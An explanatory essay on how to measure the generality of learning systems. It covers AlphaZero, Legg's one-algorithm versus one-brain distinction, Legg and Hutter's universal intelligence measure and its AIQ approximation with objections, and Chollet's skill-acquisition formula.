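# Measuring how general a learning system is

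## What it means for one system to learn many tasks

The generality of a learning system is the range of tasks it can handle without people redesigning it for each one. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is a standard example, but it also shows how ambiguous the idea can be. Starting from random play and given only the rules, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go well enough to beat a world-champion program in each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, called it "a single system that taught itself from scratch". But DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Training took about 9 hours for chess, about 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

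Researchers care about generality largely because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that their colleagues were putting too much effort into single tasks. The obvious example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, points out that Deep Blue could not play even checkers, a simpler game.

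Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is by definition about generality, whereas performance is much easier to measure when one has a specific thing in mind and can build a test around it. The interview also appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*.

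### How AlphaZero learns a game

A task is a problem with inputs, permitted outputs and a way to score success, such as sorting photographs into cats and dogs. An environment is a task that unfolds over time, in which the system acts, observes what follows and may receive a reward. Chess is an environment. In AlphaZero's version, the reward comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

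AlphaZero chooses its moves with the help of a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it. The architecture is the fixed design of the network, meaning how many layers of arithmetic it has and how they connect. The weights are the adjustable numbers, and they store whatever the network has learned for good. Training is the process that adjusts them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

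(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position on the board and θ is all the weights. The output **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a single number that estimates how the game will end.

Before each move the program runs a search, known as Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried so far. The number of times the search visits each move gives a second list of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with some result z. Training then changes the weights so as to reduce the quantity

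l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network's prediction v was far from the actual outcome z. The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The last term penalizes large weights, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. DeepMind repeated the adjustment 700,000 times for each game, using 4,096 board positions each time. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search then produces better moves for the network to imitate. Researchers call this kind of trial-and-error training reinforcement learning.

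Nothing in either formula is specific to chess, and DeepMind had to drop some methods it had used in AlphaGo Zero, its previous Go program, to achieve this. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned every position into eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero doesn't do it in any of its three games, including Go. DeepMind also gave up the special tuning it had done on AlphaGo Zero's search.

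General game playing is a field that builds programs able to accept the rules of many games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), these programs tend to be weaker players in exchange for their breadth. AlphaZero seems to have avoided this trade-off in Go. In the 2018 evaluation, it won 61% of its games against the less general AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues describe as the strongest Go player then known.

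### One algorithm or one brain

"A single system" can mean two things, which Legg calls one-algorithm and one-brain generality. One-algorithm generality means that the same learning procedure masters many tasks but starts afresh for each, as AlphaZero does. One-brain generality means that a single trained system performs many tasks without anyone resetting it or swapping its parts in between.

Will Douglas Heaven reported the distinction in an October 2020 MIT Technology Review article about whether AGI was close and worth pursuing. In a passage reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial general intelligence* (2020), Heaven calls the move from one-algorithm to one-brain "one of the biggest open challenges in AI". Heaven describes a one-brain system as a better general-purpose AI, similar to a multi-tool (a comparison credited to Legg), but does not equate it with true intelligence.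 The remark about open challenges is now dated, since language models handle mathematics, programming and conversation with one set of weights.

We can write the distinction exactly. Let S_i(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ on task i, and let c_i be the score that counts as mastery. Let A be a learning procedure, and let θ_i be the weights A produces when it trains on task i from scratch.

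- One-algorithm generality: S_i(θ_i) ≥ c_i for every task i.
- One-brain generality: there is one θ such that S_i(θ) ≥ c_i for every task i.

The two conditions differ only in the subscript on θ, which allows separate parameters for each task. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. AlphaZero meets the first for three games but fails the second. A network could also meet the second on a fixed list of games even if its training recipe were so specific to those games that it would work for nothing else.

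The second condition is easier to satisfy than it looks. A programmer could store AlphaZero's three networks in one file, with a switch that detects which board is in use and activates the matching network. If θ includes every number in the file, the combined program plays all three games with one θ and needs no reset. Most people would still hesitate to call it one brain, because nothing it learned in chess affects how it plays shogi.

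Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that learning one task has on performance at another. The three-network package is built so that transfer is zero. In a network that shares its weights among games, transfer may be positive or negative, and finding out which requires an experiment. A list of the tasks a system passes is therefore limited evidence of how unified the system is. A tester would learn more by checking whether experience with the first three games makes a fourth quicker to learn.

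DeepMind reported in 2021 that agents trained on a large variety of games in a simulated world had acquired skills that were useful in new games in that world. Fortune (2021) contrasted them with the company's earlier board-game and Atari programs, which needed retraining for each game and did not learn strategies that worked across games. Because the new games were in the same simulated world as the training games, the result is limited in how far it generalizes.

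### What can stay the same from task to task

Legg's two terms are two points on a longer scale. When a system goes from one task to the next, its developers can keep up to five things the same: the learning procedure, the architecture, the settings, the weights and the memory of past tasks.

Settings, or hyperparameters, are numbers that people choose before training, such as how much each training step can change the weights. They matter for a claim of generality because a person who retunes them for every task is doing part of the system's work. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which turned games for the Atari 2600 console into a test for AI, warned that evaluating an algorithm on a single domain discounts the expert effort needed to adapt it to another. It proposed that researchers tune their method on a small number of games and then test it on other games, ideally only once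 and with no changes afterwards.

AlphaZero used nearly the same settings for every game. According to Silver and colleagues, only the amount of random noise that makes the program explore unusual moves varied, and they scaled it to the typical number of legal moves in each game. *Learning to Play* notes that the architecture also stayed the same except for the input and output layers, since Go and chess need different descriptions of their boards and moves. People supplied those descriptions and the rules.

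Developers usually freeze the weights of a language model, a network trained to predict text, before people use it. The model can still draw on its context, which is the text or other input it can consult during a task. If someone types in the rules of an invented card game, the model can then play it without any change to its weights. Clearing the context erases those rules. This is one form of memory reset, which means erasing what a system has learned or recorded before it starts the next task. AlphaZero's fresh start for each game is a more drastic form because it erases the weights as well.

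How much information a system keeps as it works can greatly change its measured ability. The test ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores on this test for GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. The model scored 62.7% with the test makers' standard harness, which is the software that controls what a model sees, keeps and can use during a test. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores are for the same named model, so anyone who asks how well "the system" does must first decide whether the harness is part of it.

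The table lists five cases and what carries over to a new task in each. The multi-game network is a single network trained to play many games.

| | Learning procedure | Architecture | Settings | Weights | Memory of past tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional chess engine | None; people write and tune the program | Built for chess | Tuned for chess | Values tuned for chess | None |
| AlphaZero | Same | Same, except input and output layers | Same, except exploration noise | New for each game | None |
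| Multi-game network | Same | Same | Same | One set for all the games | Usually none outside the weights |
| Language model with frozen weights | Training is over | Same | Same, unless the user changes them | One set, which use does not alter | Whatever the context or harness keeps |
| Person | Same | Same brain | No clear counterpart | Connections between brain cells, which keep changing | Kept, imperfectly |

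The word "constant" means different things in the rows for the language model and the person. Both carry their weights, or the nearest biological equivalent, from one task to the next. The model's weights are identical after the task, whereas a person's brain has changed slightly, and that change is part of how the person learns. A system that counts as one brain because nobody replaces its weights may therefore still be unable to add anything to them.

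Writers use "one system" to mean different things. For AlphaZero, it means one learning procedure with one basic architecture and nearly the same settings across games. *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience* (Gibney, 2015) describes an earlier DeepMind algorithm that learned 49 arcade games and beat a professional human player in more than half of them. A comment in the article expresses surprise at "one system that can learn several games, without any tweaking", where the system is again an algorithm. For a multi-game network, the phrase means one set of weights, and for a language model it may mean the weights alone or the weights with a harness. For a person, it means an individual with a continuous history.

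Looser uses are also common, and they can inflate a claim. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI might have arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Within days the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased and more capable model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society sensibly concludes that abilities spread over several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but for Astra it is evidence only of the ability to formalise and verify a proof.

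### Doing, learning and holding

People often confuse how many tasks a system can do, how many it can learn, and how many it can retain at once. These numbers can differ widely. For example, a collection of handwritten programs for fifty board games can do fifty tasks but can't learn any.

Agent57, a later DeepMind program, learned all 57 games in the standard Atari collection, including four that earlier programs had failed at. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, a player must try many strategies before one works, and in *Solaris* and *Skiing*, a long time can pass between an action and its reward. But MIT Technology Review reported that Agent57 had to retrain for each new game, so it could play only the one it had last trained on. According to the same report, AlphaZero had the same limitation with chess, shogi and Go.

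Suppose a system trains on tasks 1 to n in order, starting each task with the weights left by the previous one. Call its weights after the last task θ*. In the earlier notation, the number of tasks the system holds is the number of i for which S_i(θ*) ≥ c_i without further practice. The system may have passed every task when it learned it and still hold only the latest, because a network that trains on something new can abruptly lose an old skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

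Training on all the tasks together avoids that difficulty. A network that sees a mixture of games from the start can hold many of them. But its score on the mixture doesn't show whether it could later add another game without the old ones in its training data. Holding many tasks is therefore weak evidence of how many more a system can learn, just as Agent57's 57 games were weak evidence of how many it could hold.

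The number of tasks a system can do depends heavily on what the tester allows. It measures the learning procedure if the tester allows retraining before every task, and the collection of networks if the tester allows a choice among stored ones. Only a test that starts one trained system and then doesn't intervene measures what Legg calls one-brain generality, and even then the three-network package would pass unless the tester also checked for transfer. For a language model, the tester must also decide whether to keep the context from one task to the next.

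These distinctions settle what a tester should hold constant, but researchers take five main positions on what to measure. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) roughly summarises Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's average performance on all possible problems, with each problem weighted by its simplicity. Others measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which AGI Society gives as the aim of ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the new institute, in its launch essay, reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Some researchers separate generality from ability by measuring how evenly a system succeeds on tasks of comparable difficulty, whether it is strong or weak overall. Bratton,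 Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, in which case no single model would need to do everything.

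## Generality as average success over all computable environments

Universal intelligence is an agent's average reward over every environment a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed it as a definition of intelligence that would fit people, animals and machines. It is the broadest of the five positions because it includes any task that a program can run and score. Its two well-known faults are that nobody can calculate the score exactly and that the score depends on a choice of programming language that the theory leaves open.

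### From informal definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter built their definition of intelligence from existing ones. Their survey *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers 70-odd informal definitions from psychologists, AI researchers and others. In *Universal Intelligence* they looked for what ten of the psychologists' definitions have in common. All ten involve an individual that interacts with something outside itself. Most mention success or adjustment, which implies a goal. Many also stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual doesn't know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat reasoning, planning and similar capacities as causes of this ability, so the definition does not list them.

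To make this exact, they used the standard reinforcement learning setup, in which the agent acts once per cycle and receives an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually find a better guess, so its total winnings depend partly on how well it learns.

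The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. "Computable" means that a program can calculate the probabilities, so E includes games of chance.
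- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, the formula needs a reference machine, a fixed universal computer on which all the programs run.

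The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. The weights have to be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Their example is a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits all four numbers and gives 58 next, but the expected answer is 10.

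A complex environment isn't always a difficult one. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want agents to benefit on average from preferring simple explanations of what they see.

### What scores high and what scores low

Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe. Deep Blue fails at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that records which rewards followed each pair of observation and action. This learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it outscores Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

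Small improvements to the basic learner raise its score, as one would hope. One environment rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't discover this, but a version that also records the previous step can. Another environment has a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, while climbing gives none and then sliding down gives a larger one. An agent must look two rewards ahead to see that climbing is worthwhile.

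The measure derives from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the environment it is in and gives each one the starting weight 2^(−K(μ)). It updates these weights as observations arrive and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the possibilities. No agent can have a higher Υ, because AIXI maximizes the weighted sum that defines Υ, but other agents can score higher than AIXI in particular environments.

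AIXI is a learning procedure that starts with no experience. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, therefore argues that the right counterpart to AIXI is a language model's architecture and training algorithm together. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

### How the reference machine can decide a ranking

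Consider two agents in three environments, A, B and C. The specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and 0 in B and C. The generalist earns 0.5 in all three. The descriptions of A, B and C are 2, 3 and 4 bits long on the first reference machine, and 4, 3 and 2 bits long on the second.

| | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
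| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| **Specialist's total** | | | 0.25 | about 0.06 |
| **Generalist's total** | | | about 0.22 | about 0.22 |

The specialist wins on the first machine and loses badly on the second, although neither agent has changed. The generalist's score is the same on both machines because it does equally well in every environment. To overtake the specialist, it would need to score about 0.57 in each environment on the first machine but only about 0.14 on the second.

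The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity partly guards against this. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first loads a translator. If the translators in both directions take at most c bits, switching machines changes each K(μ) by at most c and each agent's total by a factor of at most 2^c. Two agents are therefore certain to keep their order only if one scores more than 2^(2c) times as high as the other. In the example, c is 2, so the ratio would have to exceed 16, but on the first machine it is about 1.14. With a 10-bit translator, the ratio would have to exceed about a million.

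Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and found that it did not much affect how their basic learners ranked. But they had no principled way to pick one machine.

### Every environment is a fresh run

V(π, μ) is the reward an agent can expect when it starts from the first cycle with an empty history. Each term in the sum is therefore a separate run, and nothing the agent learned in one environment carries over to the next. Legg and Hutter mention a practical reason why a tester would have to reset the agent before each environment. If the tester worked from the shortest description to the longest, an agent that kept its memory could learn that order and exploit it.

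An agent can therefore get a high score with one-algorithm generality alone. For example, AlphaZero's learning procedure could start each game with an untrained network and lose often at first. Those losses would lower its score, but forgetting chess afterwards would not. Slow learners miss early rewards, so learning speed affects the score to some extent, but it is not the main quantity here as it is in the rival formula of the AI researcher François Chollet.

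Retention can affect Υ in one way, through a single environment that contains several tasks, such as a long period of chess followed by Go and then, without warning, chess again. This environment is computable, so it belongs to E, and an agent that had forgotten chess would lose reward in it. But it generally takes more bits to describe than chess alone, so it has a smaller weight. Since Υ is a single total, nobody could tell from it how much of an agent's score came from retention.

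The formula also applies to a trained network with frozen weights, which would start each run with the same weights and an empty context. Υ doesn't distinguish this kind of agent from one that learns everything from scratch, and it doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a gigantic table of stored answers could seem intelligent without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that the mechanism doesn't matter to them, provided the table succeeds in a wide range of environments. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero's three networks in one file would earn full credit for all three games.

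### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. Their main idea was to generate environments at random, so that nobody has to compute K(μ). If coin flips determine each bit of a program, a program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). Short programs then appear more often without any explicit weighting, and the score is a plain average over N sampled programs:

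Υ̂(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th program and V̂ is the reward the agent collected in one trial. This differs slightly from the original definition because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest.

The reference machine runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, extended with an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle the program reads the agent's recent actions, then writes a reward and an observation. The test scales the reward to lie between −100 and +100. It discards programs that never read input, never write output, or take more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. A random bit determines whether the test reverses the sign of all the rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

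Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random picks actions by chance.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
- Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) is a version of Q-learning that also passes credit back to earlier steps.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

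With 100,000 cycles per environment, the scores rose in the order of this list, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because it learns slowly. The ranking depends on how long the agents have to learn, as well as on the reference machine. In trials of 50,000 cycles, MC-AIXI's score rose steadily with the number of futures it simulated. A longer memory seemed to stop helping at about eight steps, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

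Legg and Veness then changed the number of symbols, the size of the observations and the order in which rewards and observations appear, and got qualitatively the same results. This is encouraging but limited, because all of these are variants of one machine, and Legg and Veness call their evidence a single data point. A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), matched the original scores well for Freq and the three kinds of Q-learning but got different values for MC-AIXI. This discrepancy is significant because MC-AIXI is the most sophisticated agent in the test. A later workshop paper, *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the approach to deep reinforcement learning agents.

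### The objection that nobody can compute it

No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, and no tester can run infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test serve different purposes, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, which no finite set of checks can confirm. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. A definition of intelligence based on a fixed list of tasks would have the same weakness.

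AIQ shows that testers can at least estimate something close to Υ. Another option is to shrink the problem. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much intelligence a system delivers for the energy it uses, replaces the infinite sum with a finite one:

I(π) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(π)

Pᵢ(π) is the agent's performance on task i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the task's weight. Anyone can compute the weighted score, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights. Legg and Hutter wanted to base that choice on mathematics.

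AIXI's incomputability also causes a theoretical problem. The environments in E are all computable, so none of them contains AIXI, and AIXI can't take into account that its surroundings might include itself or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this by allowing environments that include other universal agents.

### The objection that the reference machine is arbitrary

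*Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) then showed how extreme the bias can be. Hutter is also a co-author of the measure.

The choice of reference machine can make AIXI stick to any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, as long as it expects more than ε reward from that policy. The construction uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The reference machine gives this environment about half of the total weight and gives the ordinary mixture of environments only a tiny share, ε/2. AIXI never discovers that the punishment isn't real, because it never takes an action that would reveal this.

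Three results follow from this and a similar construction.

- An AIXI built with a bad reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure.
- An ordinary AIXI can score close to zero on a measure with a bad reference machine. It is enough to give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on some version of the measure.

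Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Pure prediction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor sees what happens next whether or not it guessed correctly, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so it may never correct a bad starting assumption about actions it avoids.

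Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Veness accept that problematic machines exist but expect a simple, natural one to give sensible results. They also say that very powerful agents would do well on any machine if they could train on sample environments before the test, which Leike and Hutter's agents can't do. These replies make the worst cases less worrying in practice, but they don't help much with close rankings, since a difference of two bits reversed the order in the three-environment example.

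Natural machines have proved hard to define. One proposal, requiring short translators to and from some standard machine, can still allow the bad machine. If ε is 0.001, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction must include a description of the policy, which is very short if the policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter add that this proposal only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine.

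Symmetry is another candidate. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow negative rewards and show that some machines treat reward and punishment symmetrically. On those machines, any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, so doing nothing can't earn a high score. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests symmetry as a property that a good reference machine should have. However, symmetry only constrains an environment's weight relative to that of the same environment with rewards and punishments swapped, so it doesn't determine whether chess should count for more than Go.

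A different approach is to build human knowledge into the machine. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine for a test in which AI systems must continue a sequence. The "program" is a phrase in ordinary language, and its cost in bits is low if the model finds the phrase probable. "The kings and queens of England" is therefore a cheap description of a list of monarchs, although a bare Turing machine would need the whole list. The difficulty of an item is the smallest possible value of

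cost of the phrase + log₂(number of steps the model takes to run it)

This is a version of Levin complexity, a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also penalizes long running times. Hernández-Orallo uses another language model to search for short phrases, which gives an upper limit on the difficulty. Across twelve AI models, success fell as the estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities on the test correlated at 0.76 with a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. So a weighting based on human culture can produce a useful test. But the test is not interactive, so it leaves out exploration. Legg and Veness considered an earlier test of this type incomplete for the same reason.

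### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch theorems state, roughly, that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose a program sees the labels of some items, each 0 or 1, and must predict the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels it has seen carry no information about the others, and any method will be wrong half the time. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that with |Y| possible labels, every algorithm has an expected error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y|. Some critics have concluded that no agent can be generally intelligent.

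Legg and Hutter answer that the no-free-lunch theorems assume all environments are weighted equally, which their measure doesn't do. They are right, so the theorems don't show that universal intelligence is impossible. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of the measure based on finite-state machines, which are simpler than universal computers, but that result doesn't apply to the original measure.

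However, the reply makes the measure depend heavily on Occam's razor. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems, and that the theorems give no prior reason to favour one scientist's methods over another's. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's use of a wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. AIXI scores highest because it assumes the same distribution of environments as the test, so its score can't show that the distribution is right.

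There is some evidence that a preference for simplicity is useful. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Averaged over all such functions, any learner does no better than chance on unseen inputs, but neural networks beat chance when the function is simple. Their success on real data suggests that real problems tend to be much simpler than random ones. This doesn't establish that each extra bit should halve an environment's weight.

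*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes the related criticism that the simplest problems get a very high weight. An environment whose description is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight. But there are far more long programs than short ones. In Legg and Veness's sample, almost 40% of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. At about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. So AIQ tests harder problems as well as trivial ones, but many of the harder ones have little resemblance to anything people do.

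### Legg's move to human intelligence

People might not do well on the universal measure. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness mention experiments in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in environments with three to nine states and random connections between them. They suspect that such environments suit algorithms better than people.

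In 2023 Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the work had clarified the idea of intelligence as good performance across many domains but had not settled the choice of reference machine. Since the reference machine is a free parameter, Legg now thinks the most natural choice is one meaningful to people, which is human intelligence in a human-like environment. Human intelligence is known to be possible and has changed the world profoundly, and a machine that matched it would transform the economy. The formula could reflect this choice by using a reference machine that gives more weight to the kinds of environments people live in.

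Legg and Veness considered something similar in 2011. They wrote that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, but they chose a simple one because it was easier to build. Genewein and colleagues discuss limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention a softer version that only makes the other tasks less probable. Their working definition of AGI is a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

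This change gives up much of what made the measure universal, because people must now decide which human tasks matter and how much. It also leads Legg to propose a different kind of test, which compares a system with humans on a broad set of tests of human cognitive abilities. Once a system passes them all, people should look for tasks that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they find none after a serious effort, Legg would accept that the system is an AGI for all practical purposes.

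## Generality as efficiency in learning new skills

Skill-acquisition efficiency is the rate at which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed it as a definition of intelligence because developers can give a system skill at any task they know about, either by writing the necessary knowledge into the program or by supplying as much training data as it needs. Legg and Hutter's measure counts such skill in full.

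People usually take skill at chess as a sign of intelligence. This is reasonable for a person, who must have used a more general ability to learn the game. The inference fails for a program such as Deep Blue, which didn't acquire its skill that way. Chollet attributes the intelligence in such cases to the researchers and treats the program as their product. If intelligence is the process of acquiring skills, skill at one task can't demonstrate it unless the task itself consists of learning many new tasks.

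### Levels of generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Suppose a programmer studies a thousand photographs and then writes fixed rules that separate cats from dogs. A fair test of these rules must use photographs the programmer hasn't seen. Chollet calls success on such a test "developer-aware generalisation".

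Chollet also ranks systems by how far they can generalise:

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every continuation never faces any uncertainty.
- **Local generalisation, or robustness.** The system handles new examples of a familiar task. An image classifier that labels new photographs of cats and dogs does this.
- **Broad generalisation, or flexibility.** The system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee. An example would be a robot that can enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
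- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except humans and possibly other intelligent species.

On this scale, a trained AlphaZero network generalises locally, to new positions in a game it knows. In Chollet's view, adding more games to a test doesn't help if developers know the games in advance and can prepare for each one. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the tasks that fit within human experience, and does not consider success at every possible task a reasonable goal for AI. His position is closer to Legg's later view than to the 2007 formula.

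### The formula

Chollet distinguishes the "intelligent system", which is the learning procedure with its current state, from the "skill program", which is the frozen program it generates for one task. For AlphaZero, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished chess network is the skill program. During training, the system is given situations, responds to them and receives feedback. The skill program then faces new situations without further help from the system.

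The intelligence of the system is

I = average over all tasks T in the scope of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

where the sum covers every course of training C after which the system reaches the required skill.

- The scope is the set of tasks that count.
- θ is the level of skill at which a task counts as solved, and ω is the value of reaching it. People choose both.
- p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time gets about half the credit.
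- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the solution goes beyond what the system started with and what worked in training.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives during training.

All three quantities use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as H. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has y as an input. If Sol is the shortest program that solves the task, TrainSol is the shortest program that would have been perfect in training, and IS₀ is the initial system, then

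GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σ [H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t)] / H(Sol), summed over all training steps t

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a small example. A program is given two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true), and must then label −0.1, which is true. The shortest rule that fits the first two points is "true if positive", which gets the third wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits past data may therefore work poorly on new data. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, wanted agents that prefer simple explanations to score higher on their measure.

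The next table compares three imaginary systems on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. All three always reach the required skill, and ω and θ are both 1.

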